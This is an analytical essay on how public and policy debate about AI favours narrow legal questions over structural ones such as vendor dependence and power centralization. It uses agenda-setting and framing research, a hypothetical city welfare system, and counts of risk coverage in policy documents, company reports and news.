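# How public debate about AI is channelled toward narrow legal questions

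## The claim and the ideas behind it

In the debates on drone strikes, autonomous weapons and artificial intelligence (AI), critics have complained that people argue mostly about whether a particular use is lawful, and much less about who decides, who gains power and whether anyone can still change course. *Legal framing* is the habit of treating "is this lawful?" as the main question about a practice; its critics call it legalistic. The political scientist Tom Gregory made this complaint about drones in a 2015 post on the blog Duck of Minerva, *Drones, targeted killings and the limitations of international law*, though he granted that people can use the law effectively. Others defend legal argument more strongly, holding that large worries achieve nothing until somebody turns them into legal claims.

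Since the 1960s, political scientists and communication scholars have studied how societies come to debate some issues and not others. Their concepts of agenda-setting, framing and non-decisions help turn the critics' complaint into a claim that evidence could support or refute.

### A city buys a welfare system

Suppose a city buys an AI system to decide welfare claims. A resident applies, the software checks the application against other records and approves or refuses it, and the resident gets a letter. Within a few months, a reporter, a legal aid lawyer and a council member have questions.

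Some of these are *narrow legal questions*, meaning questions about whether a particular act by a particular party breaks an existing rule. Did the city give claimants proper notice of the refusal and the reasons for it? Does the system refuse disabled people, or people of one ethnic group, more often than others in a way that discrimination law forbids? Does a refused claimant have a working right of appeal? A court can in principle answer each of these questions yes or no.

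Others are *structural questions*: who holds power, who depends on whom, and which choices remain open, even when nobody has broken a rule. One is whether officials can still overrule the system. A caseworker may have an override button but, with a hundred files a day, little time to use it. Another is whether the city can leave the vendor. After five years the case records may be in the vendor's own format, and the people who knew how to assess a claim by hand may have retired. A third is who sets the criteria. An unelected engineer who picks the score above which a claim is flagged as possible fraud is making welfare policy.

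Specialists know these worries well. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* presents a database of over 1,700 risks from 74 existing frameworks, with categories that include unfair discrimination, the centralization of power, and the "loss of human agency and autonomy". This last category covers cases where people delegate key decisions to AI systems or where the systems' decisions diminish human control. Here, *loss of human agency* means a decline in people's real ability to make, contest and reverse decisions, as individuals or as societies. The fact that experts have listed these risks does not show how often policy documents address them.

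Answering one kind of question does not answer the other. The city could pass every legal test and still be unable to process a single claim without the vendor. It could also send useless letters, use a biased model and fail every test, yet keep a full staff of caseworkers who could switch the system off tomorrow. A question is narrow if it is only about whether an existing rule was broken. Wider questions can also involve the law, since a council can write exit terms into a contract or pass an ordinance that requires a human decision.

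### Agenda-setting

*Agenda-setting* is the process by which some issues, and not others, come to seem in need of attention from the public or policymakers. The political scientist Bernard Cohen gave the idea its best-known wording in 1963, when he wrote that the press may often fail at telling people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about".

Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw tested the idea during the 1968 US presidential campaign and published the result in 1972. According to *Agenda-Setting Theory* (Weiss, 2009), they asked 100 registered but uncommitted voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, "What are you most concerned about these days?", and told them to leave aside what politicians were saying and name the two or three main things the government should do something about. Meanwhile, they analysed the political news in the nine outlets these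 voters used: four local newspapers, *The New York Times*, *Time*, *Newsweek* and the evening news on NBC and CBS. *The Agenda-Setting Theory* (McCombs and Valenzuela, 2007) explains that the study ranked issues for the public by the share of voters who named them, and for the media by their share of coverage. The two rankings matched almost perfectly.

McCombs and Shaw took this to mean that the news teaches people how much importance to attach to an issue. But the match has other possible explanations. Editors may follow their audiences, since news companies study what people want to read and supply it. Or events such as an earthquake or a war may shape both lists at once. McCombs and Valenzuela concede that Chapel Hill gave only limited evidence of causality, and say that researchers therefore turned to panel studies, which question the same people repeatedly, in the 1972 and 1976 elections.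 Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982), in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, wrote that "stunningly successful" was a considerable overstatement on the evidence available by then, because most researchers had compared the two lists at a single moment, although the theory concerned change over time.

Their answer was to alter the news. They paid residents of the New Haven area $20 to come to Yale and watch what looked like recordings of the previous evening's newscast, into which the researchers had spliced old network stories. In the first experiment, 13 people saw four stories about weaknesses in US defences, eighteen minutes in all, and 15 people saw newscasts with none. The first group ranked defence sixth of eight national problems on day one and second, behind inflation, by day six, while its rank in the control group hardly changed.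 In a second experiment, with 44 people, pollution rose from fifth to second among those who saw stories about it. Extra stories about inflation changed nothing, probably because participants already rated its importance at 18.5 out of 20 at the start. The groups were tiny, but people were assigned to them at random, so the changes can be attributed to the newscasts. *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (King, Schneer and White, 2017) later reported a similar result outside the laboratory, from a randomized experiment with news articles on policy subjects. Over a week, the articles added some 13,000 Twitter posts in the policy areas they covered, or about 63 per cent of a normal day's volume.

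So the influence is real but uneven. McCombs, in *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*, reports that most comparisons of media and public rankings of issues give correlations of +.50 or better, where +1 would mean identical order. Among voters with little interest in an election, however, the correlation with television's priorities was only +.05, compared with +.55 among those who found the election both important and confusing. Americans also declined to judge the president by the Clinton–Lewinsky scandal, despite constant news coverage. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004), in *Agenda-Setting Research*, call the evidence mixed but mostly positive, and find it stronger for issues that people do not experience directly.

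That last finding is relevant to the welfare system. Claimants know when their rent money hasn't arrived, whether or not a newspaper reports it. But residents don't notice a file format in their daily lives, and they will probably learn that their city cannot leave its vendor from a journalist or not at all. If that is right, structural questions depend on coverage more than legal ones do.

Agenda-setting studies mostly rank whole topics, such as crime or inflation, whereas the critics seldom deny that AI gets attention and complain instead about which side of it does. Weaver and colleagues describe a second level of agenda-setting, at which news coverage makes some attributes of an issue more prominent than others. In their example, the share of Texans who named crime as the country's most important problem rose from 2 per cent to more than a third between 1992 and 1994, while the crime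 rate was falling. Public concern correlated with the amount of crime coverage (+.70), and slightly more strongly with the number of stories that presented crime as a threat to the average person (+.78). The way journalists presented crime seems to have mattered, as well as how much they covered it.

### Framing

*Framing* (Entman, 1993), the usual reference, defines framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient, meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. A frame promotes a particular definition of a problem, a cause, a moral judgment or a remedy, and may include all four. Entman's example is American foreign news that used the Cold War frame. It treated a civil war abroad as the problem, blamed communist rebels, condemned atheistic aggression and presented US support for the other side as the remedy.

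The four functions make it easy to lay two accounts of the same welfare system side by side.

| Function | Legal framing | Structural framing |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | The city refused claimants without telling them why | The city can no longer decide a claim without the vendor |
| Cause | A badly drafted letter | A contract without exit terms, and the loss of experienced caseworkers |
| Moral judgment | The city failed in its duty to claimants | Officials gave away a power that voters had lent them |
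| Remedy | New letters and fresh hearings | Trained staff, published criteria, a way out of the contract |

Both columns could be true at the same time. Entman is concerned about what happens to people who read only one. He cites Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the choice was between saving 200 for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, 72 per cent took the certain option. When the same outcomes were stated as deaths to other participants, only 22 per cent took the certain option. Entman concludes that what a frame omits may matter as much as what it includes, because people cannot easily weigh an interpretation they have never encountered.

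A frame can also persist through fierce argument. Before the Gulf War of 1991, Entman writes, American elites disagreed openly over whether to attack Iraq soon or try sanctions first, and the news covered both sides. Hardly anyone in the debate proposed negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, and by ordinary journalistic standards such a proposal was not newsworthy. Legal disputes easily follow the same pattern. The city's lawyer and the claimants' lawyer may argue for two years over whether the letter amounted to notice, and a reader who follows every hearing will hear both sides of that question but no other question.

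Entman thinks audiences can resist a frame because they bring their own ideas to what they read. Someone with firm views on civil liberties, for example, may reject compulsory AIDS testing even when a pollster describes it purely as a public health measure. A frame's presence in the news therefore does not prove that readers have adopted it.

### Non-decisions

Both of these literatures deal with issues that somebody raises, whereas a *non-decision* excludes an issue before anyone has to decide on it. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz introduced the idea in 1962 to challenge political scientists who measured power by who won open disputes. Their *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963) develops the idea, describing the practice as "limiting the scope of actual decision-making to 'safe' issues" by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. They took the phrase "mobilization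 of bias" from the American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, and it refers to the way a community's rules and habits favour some issues over others before any argument starts. The social theorist Steven Lukes later added that power may also work by shaping what people want, so that no grievance forms.

Bachrach and Baratz take their example from a study of a small American town, which the study calls Springdale. The school administrators there had real grievances but kept quiet, though nobody had turned them down. They knew that rural values dominated the town, that it decided everything by unanimous vote, and that few of its leaders came from the professions. Something similar could easily happen in the city's benefits office. A manager might worry about dependence on the vendor, but fill in the procurement form without raising the concern because it has sections on price, data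 protection and discrimination law and none on how to leave. Bachrach and Baratz distinguish this from a case in which the council debates an exit clause and rejects it as too expensive, which would be a decision, possibly a bad one.

Bachrach and Baratz argue that although a non-decision itself may be invisible, researchers can still study the grievance and the procedures that kept it off the agenda. In the city's case, a researcher could interview the manager and read the form. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) raises a different objection, that the concept lumps together issues that someone has covertly suppressed and issues that fall victim to a general bias in the system. This is a good objection, and it matters in practice here, because a vendor who persuades the mayor's office to keep exit terms out of the tender exercises power in a way that an outdated form does not. The lack of debate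 about a structural question is therefore weak evidence that anyone wanted to avoid it.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

Critics of legal framing often run together three claims, and each could be true while the others are false.

One idea behind the claim is *selection*, meaning that journalists, legislators and campaigners take up legal questions more often than structural ones. A researcher could partly test this by sorting news stories, council minutes and consultation responses about the welfare system by the kind of question each raises. But the count needs a benchmark. If eight stories in ten concern notice and appeals, that shows selection only if those issues make up a smaller share of the concerns raised by the people involved. Interviews with claimants, caseworkers and council members could supply the comparison. This idea is wrong if structural questions get about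 the same share of coverage as they have in people's own complaints.

The *transformation* claim is that a structural concern narrows once someone takes it to a lawyer or an agency. *Dispute transformation* is the change a grievance undergoes as it becomes a claim that a court or agency can decide. A claimant may begin with "nobody at the city can tell me how this works, and nobody there can change it" and end, eighteen months later, with a ruling that paragraph two of the letter was inadequate. Researchers can test the claim by following individual complaints from the first phone call to the final order. It would count against the claim if the original demand often survived, for example in settlements that oblige the city to keep caseworkers with real authority to overrule the software. So would a finding that most claimants only ever wanted an adequate letter and their money.

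*Crowding out* happens when attention to one question reduces attention to, or concern about, another. It is the most serious of the three charges and the hardest to establish, because it requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Low interest in vendor dependence is not evidence of crowding out if interest was already low before the lawsuit. The best evidence would come from experiments that randomly assign people to read about the legal dispute, the dependence, or neither, and then ask how much each problem worries them. Researchers could also check whether stories about dependence become rarer after a lawsuit begins, compared with similar cities where nobody sued. If concern about both problems rises, the claim is wrong. That is quite possible, since a lawsuit can force the city to hand over the contract, which reporters can then use to write about the dependence.

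The Yale newscasts offer an early hint that concern about one problem may reduce concern about others. For each problem, the researchers calculated how far viewers' final ratings of its importance were above or below what their first answers predicted. In the group that saw the defence stories, five of the seven other problems scored lower than in the control group; pollution, for instance, scored −0.58 against +0.60. None of those differences was statistically significant, but with 28 people in the experiment, only a large effect could have been. The design also shows why attention and concern need to be measured separately. To keep the newscasts at their normal length, the researchers usually cut one story for each one they added. Airtime is fixed, so a story about the lawsuit does displace another from the evening news, but people's capacity for worry may or may not be fixed in the same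 way.

### The case for legal questions

Legal questions may dominate public debate because they are better questions to debate. The claimant with unpaid rent has a problem this month. Anyone can check whether the letter gave reasons by reading it, and statisticians can compare refusal rates between groups. If the answer is bad, a court can order the city to act by a certain date. "Can officials still decide otherwise?" is a good question too, but people disagree about how to measure the answer, and no institution is clearly responsible for fixing the problem. On this view, legal questions get more attention because editors, lawyers and citizens spend their limited time where it can do some good. McCombs's finding that news coverage sets the agenda only when people find it relevant gives this view some support, since it suggests that the public is selective about the news it hears.

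Defenders of legal framing can add that the framing research does not by itself show that such framing is wrong, since every frame omits something. A purely structural account of the welfare system, limited to contracts and dependence, would leave out the tenant facing eviction, and it is not clear why that would be better than leaving out the structure. An omission matters when nobody else in the debate is asking the missing question.

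The narrow legal questions can also raise structural ones. A right of appeal is worth having only if someone at the city can overrule the software, so a court that takes appeals seriously has to ask whether officials can do that. A duty to give reasons pushes the city to find out what the criteria are, and it may discover that it does not know. The critics' best reply is that this works only for structural questions that are tied to a legal one. Dependence on the vendor is not, because the city can send flawless decision letters and hear every appeal fairly while losing the ability to run its welfare office on its own.

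One way to test the two views would be to make the structural questions as clear as the legal ones. The city could publish quarterly figures on how often caseworkers overrule the system and what replacing the vendor would cost. If reporters and council members then started asking about dependence, the defenders would be largely right that structural questions had lost out because they were vague. If the debate stayed on the letters, the cause would be habit, procedure or somebody's interest. But a city has little reason to collect such figures until someone demands them.

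## Which AI risks policy documents cover and which they leave out

Testing the selection claim for policy documents requires a count of which risks they cover and a benchmark to compare it with. Researchers at the MIT AI Risk Initiative and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, have now made the count by sorting about 1,000 AI governance documents by risk. A survey in late 2025, in which 272 specialists judged how much harm each of the same risks could do, provides a rougher benchmark.

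### Sorting a thousand documents

The documents come from AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, which CSET maintains. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, AGORA collects laws, regulations, standards and similar texts that "directly and substantively address" the development, deployment or use of AI. It also includes proposed bills. It would leave out a general procurement law, even if the city in the earlier example had bought its welfare system under that law.

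Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, tested the method on more than 950 of these documents, using a large language model to read them. CSET reports that they first compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to do the rest. With 24 risks to check in each document, this small test gave 144 judgments per model. That is enough to tell a poor model from a decent one, but a rarely discussed risk may have come up in only one or two of the documents, or in none.

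The model judged how well each document covers each of the 24 risk categories in the Initiative's taxonomy. An update in April 2026, which CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) summarises, extended the work to more than 1,000 documents. According to learnbydoingwithsteven's newsletter summary of that report, the team also replaced a five-point scale with a more reliable three-point one (no, minimal or good coverage) and rewrote the model's instructions to make it less overconfident.

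In the updated results, the MIT AI Risk Initiative finds that the largest numbers of documents cover these five risks:

- security weaknesses in AI systems;
- governance failure, meaning rules and oversight that do not keep pace with AI;
- lack of capability or robustness, meaning systems that fail when conditions change;
- loss of privacy;
- lack of transparency.

The fewest documents cover AI welfare (the treatment of AI systems that might be sentient), multi-agent risks (what can go wrong when many AI systems interact), the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort, power centralization and environmental harm. The pilot gave similar results at both extremes, with governance failure, security and transparency covered most and AI welfare, multi-agent risks and devaluation covered least.

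These lists could give critics of legal framing some support, but they fit the critics' argument only loosely. Privacy and transparency are close to the narrow legal questions about the welfare system, such as whether the city gave claimants its reasons, and power centralization is clearly a structural question. But security and robustness are mostly engineering problems, which a court would find no easier to handle than dependence on a vendor. Governance failure is also a structural worry, because it concerns whether anyone can still control the technology.

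Governance failure may not belong on the list of most covered risks. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warned that the model did not handle the category well enough to support ranking it there. The current page drops that warning but says that the model tends to overestimate coverage when a document uses governance-related language. Nearly every AI bill sets up some kind of oversight, so the model could easily count them all as covering governance failure. The earlier page also printed the taxonomy's code for a different risk, the loss of a shared sense of reality, beside the words "environmental harm", so the last entry on the list of least covered risks is a little less certain than the others.

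Loss of human agency appears on neither list. With 24 categories and five on each list, it ranks somewhere from sixth to nineteenth, so policymakers do not neglect it more than any other risk. The category is also a poor fit for the structural questions in this debate, because it covers feelings of disempowerment and the loss of mental skills as well as delegated decisions. A city that cannot process a claim without its vendor would fall partly under this category and partly under two others, power centralization and overreliance on AI. A document about such a city might score "minimal" on all three.

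### The experts' benchmark

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which panelists answer the same questions several times and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The panel had 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, held in September, October and November 2025. Experts rated only the risks on which they claimed expertise, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

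For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". The severity score is in effect the average level, weighted by those points. An expert who gave 20 points to catastrophic, 30 to severe, 40 to substantial and 10 to minor would have a score of 3.6.

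The experts did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies carry on as now, then assuming that they take "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures. Under the first assumption, three risks tie for the highest mean severity, at 3.49: dangerous capabilities (AI with abilities such as deception or weapons design), competitive dynamics (an AI race that encourages unsafe releases), and the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks. Power centralization follows at 3.47 and false information at 3.44. The differences between these five scores are too small to be meaningful.

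The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from power centralization by 2030 at 18 per cent, with a confidence interval from about 12 to 25. They gave 18 of the 24 risks a chance of at least 10 per cent. Even with pragmatic measures, five risks stayed above 10 per cent, including environmental harm at 12 and power centralization at 11. One panellist called power centralization "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because those who develop AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits.

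All 272 panellists, whatever their specialism, also chose up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks led with 26.8 per cent, followed by power centralization with 23.5 per cent. The table compares the two studies.

| Risk | Coverage in the AGORA documents | Experts' severity ranking (score out of 5) | Experts naming it a top concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses, robustness, privacy, transparency | Each among the five most covered | Outside the top five | Outside the top five |
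| Governance failure | Among the five most covered, but doubtful | Outside the top five | Outside the top five |
| Dangerous capabilities | In between | Joint 1st (3.49) | 21.6% (joint 4th) |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | In between | Joint 1st (3.49) | 26.8% (1st) |
| Competitive dynamics | In between | Joint 1st (3.49) | Outside the top five |
| False information | In between | 5th (3.44) | Outside the top five |
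| Loss of human agency | In between | Outside the top five | Outside the top five |
| Power centralization | Among the five least covered | 4th (3.47) | 23.5% (2nd) |
| Devaluation of human effort, environmental harm, multi-agent risks | Each among the five least covered | Outside the top five | Outside the top five |

None of the five most covered risks is among the five that experts consider most severe, but this could easily be chance. If coverage and severity were unrelated, two sets of five drawn from 24 risks would have no overlap about one time in four. On average, one of the five least covered risks would also be among the five most severe, and exactly one is. The comparison therefore gives no sign that coverage either rises or falls with the severity experts assign. The case that policy documents neglect a severe risk rests almost entirely on power centralization.

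The experts' side of that case is fairly solid. Saeri and colleagues list several reasons to distrust the size of the estimates. The panellists study AI risks and have no record as forecasters, many may have volunteered because they were worried, and 79 per cent came from Europe or North America. Forecasting tournaments have produced figures between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent for 2030, though for a much worse catastrophe (800 million deaths instead of one million). But a panel that overestimates every risk can still rank them in roughly the right order. A more serious objection is that only the 80 or so people who specialise in power centralization rated its severity, and specialists tend to think their subject matters. However, power centralization also came second when the whole panel chose its top concerns.

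### Loss of human agency in the Delphi study

The Delphi study supports the critics less on loss of human agency. That risk scored at most 3.44 for severity, the score of the fifth-ranked risk, and at most 21.6 per cent of the panel named it a top concern. Its estimated chance of catastrophe under pragmatic measures must lie between 5 and 10 per cent, because all 24 risks stayed at 5 per cent or more and it was not among the five that stayed above 10 per cent. The panel was familiar with the subject, as 127 of its 272 members claimed expertise in it, compared with 84 for weapons and cyberattacks.

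Experts seem to rank loss of human agency somewhere below the top risks, and policy documents seem to give it a middling amount of coverage. These figures are not evidence that policymakers have neglected this risk.

The expert score calls for some caution, however, because its severity scale doesn't measure whether people can still make decisions and reverse them. The scale's ten columns are physical harm, infrastructure, property, financial loss, environment, toxic content, differential treatment, human and civil rights, democratic norms, and privacy. An expert who feared that welfare offices everywhere would forget how to assess a claim would have to record this under "democratic norms" or "human/civil rights", whose examples are voter suppression and the suppression of rights. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find it easier to picture the thresholds for security harms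 than for gradual social and economic change.

The neighbouring category of overreliance and unsafe use came eighth among the panel's top concerns but only twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest either that people find risks outside their own field more striking, or that the concern includes things the scale does not capture. If the second explanation is right, the scale may also have missed part of the harm from lost agency. This is a guess, because the first explanation could account for the gap on its own.

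Saeri and colleagues found that panellists rated AI users and affected members of the public as the most vulnerable, but gave them little responsibility for fixing the problem. The panellists assigned that responsibility mainly to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. One panellist wrote that affected people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk". The claimant in the welfare example is in this position because they can appeal against a letter but have no say in the contract.

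### What companies acknowledge

Lawmakers write to regulate other people, while companies write mainly for investors and customers. So if both leave out the same risk, the reason probably isn't specific to legislatures.

For *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) sampled the world's 100 largest listed companies and another 100 chosen at random from the next 900. They searched 539 documents, including every company's annual report, for any statement that recognised one of the 24 risks. A language model did the first coding and people checked every result. Of the largest 100 companies, 32 per cent acknowledged no AI risk, as did an estimated 62 per cent of the largest 1,000.

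Of the 100 largest companies, 41 per cent acknowledged discrimination, the most for any risk. Weapons and cyberattacks followed at 35 per cent, fraud at 29, privacy at 26 and the devaluation of human creativity at 25. None acknowledged power centralization or competitive dynamics. Across all the risks except AI welfare, there was no clear relation between how severe experts rated a risk and how often companies acknowledged it (correlation −0.16, confidence interval −0.54 to 0.28).

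Power centralization is almost absent from both company and policy documents, but the two differ on some other social risks. The devaluation of human effort is among the least covered risks in AGORA, yet a quarter of the largest companies acknowledge it, and 16 per cent acknowledge environmental harm. Companies might omit power centralization because few would warn their shareholders that the firm could become too powerful.

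Only four of the largest 100 companies acknowledged loss of human agency as a risk, all of them in the information sector, and the estimate for the largest 1,000 is 0.4 per cent. Yet in the Delphi ratings that Saeri and colleagues matched with companies, experts rated the responsibility of organisations that deploy AI for this risk at about 4.2 out of 5. The city in the welfare example deploys AI, though the sample included no cities.

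These figures call for caution because the risks a company writes about may differ from those it manages. The sample also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not publicly listed. Still, public documents are most of what outsiders can see, and they largely omit structural risks.

### Whether low coverage means neglect

The AGORA counts cannot establish which AI risks policy covers, first because of where the documents come from. Most are American, most of those are federal, and the collection consists largely of proposals. US state legislators introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, about as many as the 147 AI-related laws that CSET counts Congress as having enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. A collection weighted toward federal proposals reflects what federal policymakers write much better than it reflects the rules Americans live under, let alone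 those in Europe or China.

Counting documents also ignores legal force. A bill that died in committee counts the same as a statute with fines, and a passing reference can earn a score of "minimal". *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, provides an independent check. It scores 21 laws, standards and company policies on 29 types of risk by what they require people to do. Its results partly match the document counts. Its average scores are highest for alignment and control (1.04) and lowest for human and societal risks (0.35) and economic and systemic risks (0.30).

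Its list of risks that existing policy does not clearly cover includes "capability atrophy", the loss of skills that people no longer use, as happens in the city when the experienced caseworkers retire. But governance and institutional risks, which include the concentration of AI laboratories, rank second at 0.85, which seems inconsistent with the idea that rule-makers ignore power. The scores are one person's judgments and should count for less than the larger mapping, but they suggest that the thin coverage of social and economic risks is not only due to counting weak documents.

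AGORA also deliberately leaves out laws that don't mention AI, including most labour and environmental law and the competition statutes that restrain dominant firms. Saeri and colleagues write that the structural forces behind risks such as power centralization belong to competition policy, labour protections and governance arrangements, more than to the safety teams of AI developers. If a regulator used an old antitrust law to block a merger between two AI companies, AGORA's count for power centralization would not change. This exclusion can explain only part of the gap, though, because privacy also has general statutes, and lawmakers still write about it in AI documents more than about almost any other risk.

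Another explanation is that AI governance is new. The earlier version of the map's page described the emphasis on model safety as a sign of where legislators were willing to direct attention and resources, but noted that the topic was new. The current page suggests more cautiously that coverage may reflect how mature a topic is in policy debate, whether technical or legal frameworks exist to deal with it, or how directly a risk matches established regulatory concepts. For example, a council member can copy a privacy clause from another city but may find no model text on dependence on a vendor.

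Defenders of legal framing can accept this explanation, since it means that lawmakers work on what they can fix. But it does not refute the critics, whose complaint is very nearly that risks get written up when they match existing regulatory concepts. In Bachrach and Baratz's terms, this could be a non-decision that nobody intended. The two sides disagree about whether the gap is temporary. If it is, documents about power centralization should become more common over the next few years, as lawyers and economists work out what a rule against it would look like. The October 2025 pilot and the April 2026 update are too close together to show a trend, and the change of scale between them would make the comparison unreliable anyway.

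## How news coverage and lobbying select the questions

By the time a legislator drafts a clause on an issue such as vendor dependence, reporters have usually written about it, companies have argued over it, and a campaign group may have adopted it. All of these people have limited time, and how they spend it may explain why some questions about AI reach the drafting stage and others never do.

### Why reporters prefer events with a date

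Suppose the reporter in the welfare example can pitch two stories. The first is about a claimant who is suing the city. The hearing is on Thursday, the court file is full of documents to quote, and both sides have lawyers who return calls. The second is about the city losing the ability to run its own benefits office over about four years. There is no single event to report, and the caseworkers who know most about it have retired or fear losing their jobs if they talk. The second story can wait until next month, so the reporter has a good reason to write the first one now.

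The sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk explained such choices by scarcity in *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988). They argued that problems compete for attention in "public arenas" such as newspapers, legislatures, courts and campaign groups. Each arena has a limited carrying capacity, since a newspaper has only so many columns, a committee so many hearing days, and a reader so much time and sympathy. A problem's seriousness alone cannot explain how much attention it gets. Much depends on what the people who run an arena look for, such as drama, novelty, and a fit with familiar cultural themes and their own timetable. Hilgartner and Bosk add that rival definitions of the same problem also compete. The refusal letters and the dependence on the vendor compete in this way for whatever space "AI in the benefits office" has won.

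A question that gets attention in the press, a legislature or a court tends to get it in the others too, because reporters cover hearings, legislators read newspapers, and lawyers find clients through both. Questions already being argued in a lawsuit therefore have a head start.

The model is easier to illustrate than to test, because almost any outcome can be attributed to drama or novelty after the event. Capacity can also expand. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC, 2025) collected 293,729 mainstream articles on generative AI from January 2022 to July 2025, so there was clearly room for the subject as a whole.

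A reporter who covers the slower story still needs someone to quote. The political scientist W. Lance Bennett argued in *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States* (1990) that journalists "index" their coverage to official opinion, reporting about as wide a range of views as government insiders hold. Bennett studied how *The New York Times* covered US funding for the contras, the rebels who fought Nicaragua's government in the 1980s. Critical opinions were common in the paper while Congress resisted the funding and dwindled once Congress gave way, although polls showed that most Americans still opposed it. If the city's council members argue only about the letters, the local paper will probably do the same. But if one council member asks in public how the city would leave its vendor, the paper has an official to quote and a disagreement to report, which widens the range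 of views it covers.

### What the counts of AI news show

In AI coverage, company executives may play the part that Bennett gave to officials. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a 2018 analysis of British news in which nearly 60 per cent of AI articles were prompted by an industry product, initiative or announcement. García-García, Chaqués-Bonafont and Fernández-i-Marín (2026), in *Supplementary Materials for ‘Echoes of influence’*, describe a newer method that uses a language model to extract every organisation an article names. Economic actors appeared about 85 per cent of the time in 37,954 articles published between 2018 and 2024 in eight leading Italian, Spanish, British and American newspapers.

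Tech Policy Press' *Interrogating mainstream reporting on artificial intelligence* found that 67 per cent of the people *The New York Times* quoted on AI worked in commercial technology, while 3.5 per cent of the people the newspaper mentioned came from civil society organisations. The newspaper tended to present experts from outside the industry as sceptics. *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (2026), by the media-monitoring firm Carma, evaluated 12,000 articles for 2025 and found that OpenAI alone received 22 per cent of all coverage of AI companies.

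A product launch is as convenient as a lawsuit for a reporter on deadline, because it has a date, a spokesperson and a press pack, but it raises no legal question. The prominence of industry sources in news coverage is therefore good evidence that reporters follow events, but it does little to show that they favour legal questions.

The most useful recent count of the subjects of AI news is in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). It draws on English-language articles published online in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, identified the harms reported in each article and sorted them into the seven broad domains of the MIT taxonomy, which also underlies the AGORA counts. It found at least one harm in 12,385 articles. The table gives the share of each country's articles that covered each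 of four domains; an article could fall under several.

| Country | Socioeconomic and environmental | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxicity | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 18.4% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% | 21.9% |
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% | 18.9% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% | 16.4% |
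| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% | 15.4% |

Loss of human agency falls under human–computer interaction, a domain that also includes over-reliance and unsafe use. This domain had the least coverage, appearing in 9.3 per cent of articles. That supports the critics better than the AGORA documents did, where loss of agency ranked somewhere in the middle, though the model was least accurate on this domain. But the socioeconomic domain, which includes power centralization and governance failure, came first or second everywhere except Israel, so newspaper readers seem to meet structural subjects fairly often. It is hard to say how often, because the domain also covers jobs and energy use, and an article about a data centre's water supply counts the same as one about who controls the technology. The sample also leaves out most paywalled journalism, and the researchers could download only 17.5 per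 cent of the articles they had listed.

Allaham and colleagues sorted articles by harm and did not record what prompted each story. An article on biased lending might have come from a lawsuit, a university study or a press release. Slightly more relevant evidence comes from *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, for which Birhane, Angius and colleagues coded 100 news articles by hand in 2026, looking for ways in which companies influence AI regulation. The researchers had collected 25 of the articles themselves. The other 75 came from Reuters and were mostly published around three global AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the first set and 3 per cent of the Reuters set. Across both sets, 17 per cent of articles reported a company disregarding existing law.

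This is roughly what the Thursday hearing would suggest, since a news agency can report a fine on the day it is issued, while lobbying seldom produces an event with a date. But the evidence is thin, because the 25 articles came from people who were looking for corporate influence, and the two coders of each article at first agreed exactly on only 21 of the 100.

General newsroom habits also shape AI coverage. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, had two language models state the moral of 8,924 AI stories from twelve English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. The moral was a call for caution more often in North American stories than in the others, by 15.1 percentage points, but the gap fell to 5.0 points after the researchers allowed for how negative each story was overall. American and Canadian outlets were less negative about AI than about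 other subjects, with negative stories making up an estimated 33.1 per cent of AI coverage and 40.8 per cent of a comparison set. Piper and Pearman also note that several studies from 2020 to 2024 found that the press often treated ethical questions about AI as practical or procedural matters and less often as moral ones. This is close to the critics' complaint, although "procedural" is broader than "legal".

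### Policy windows

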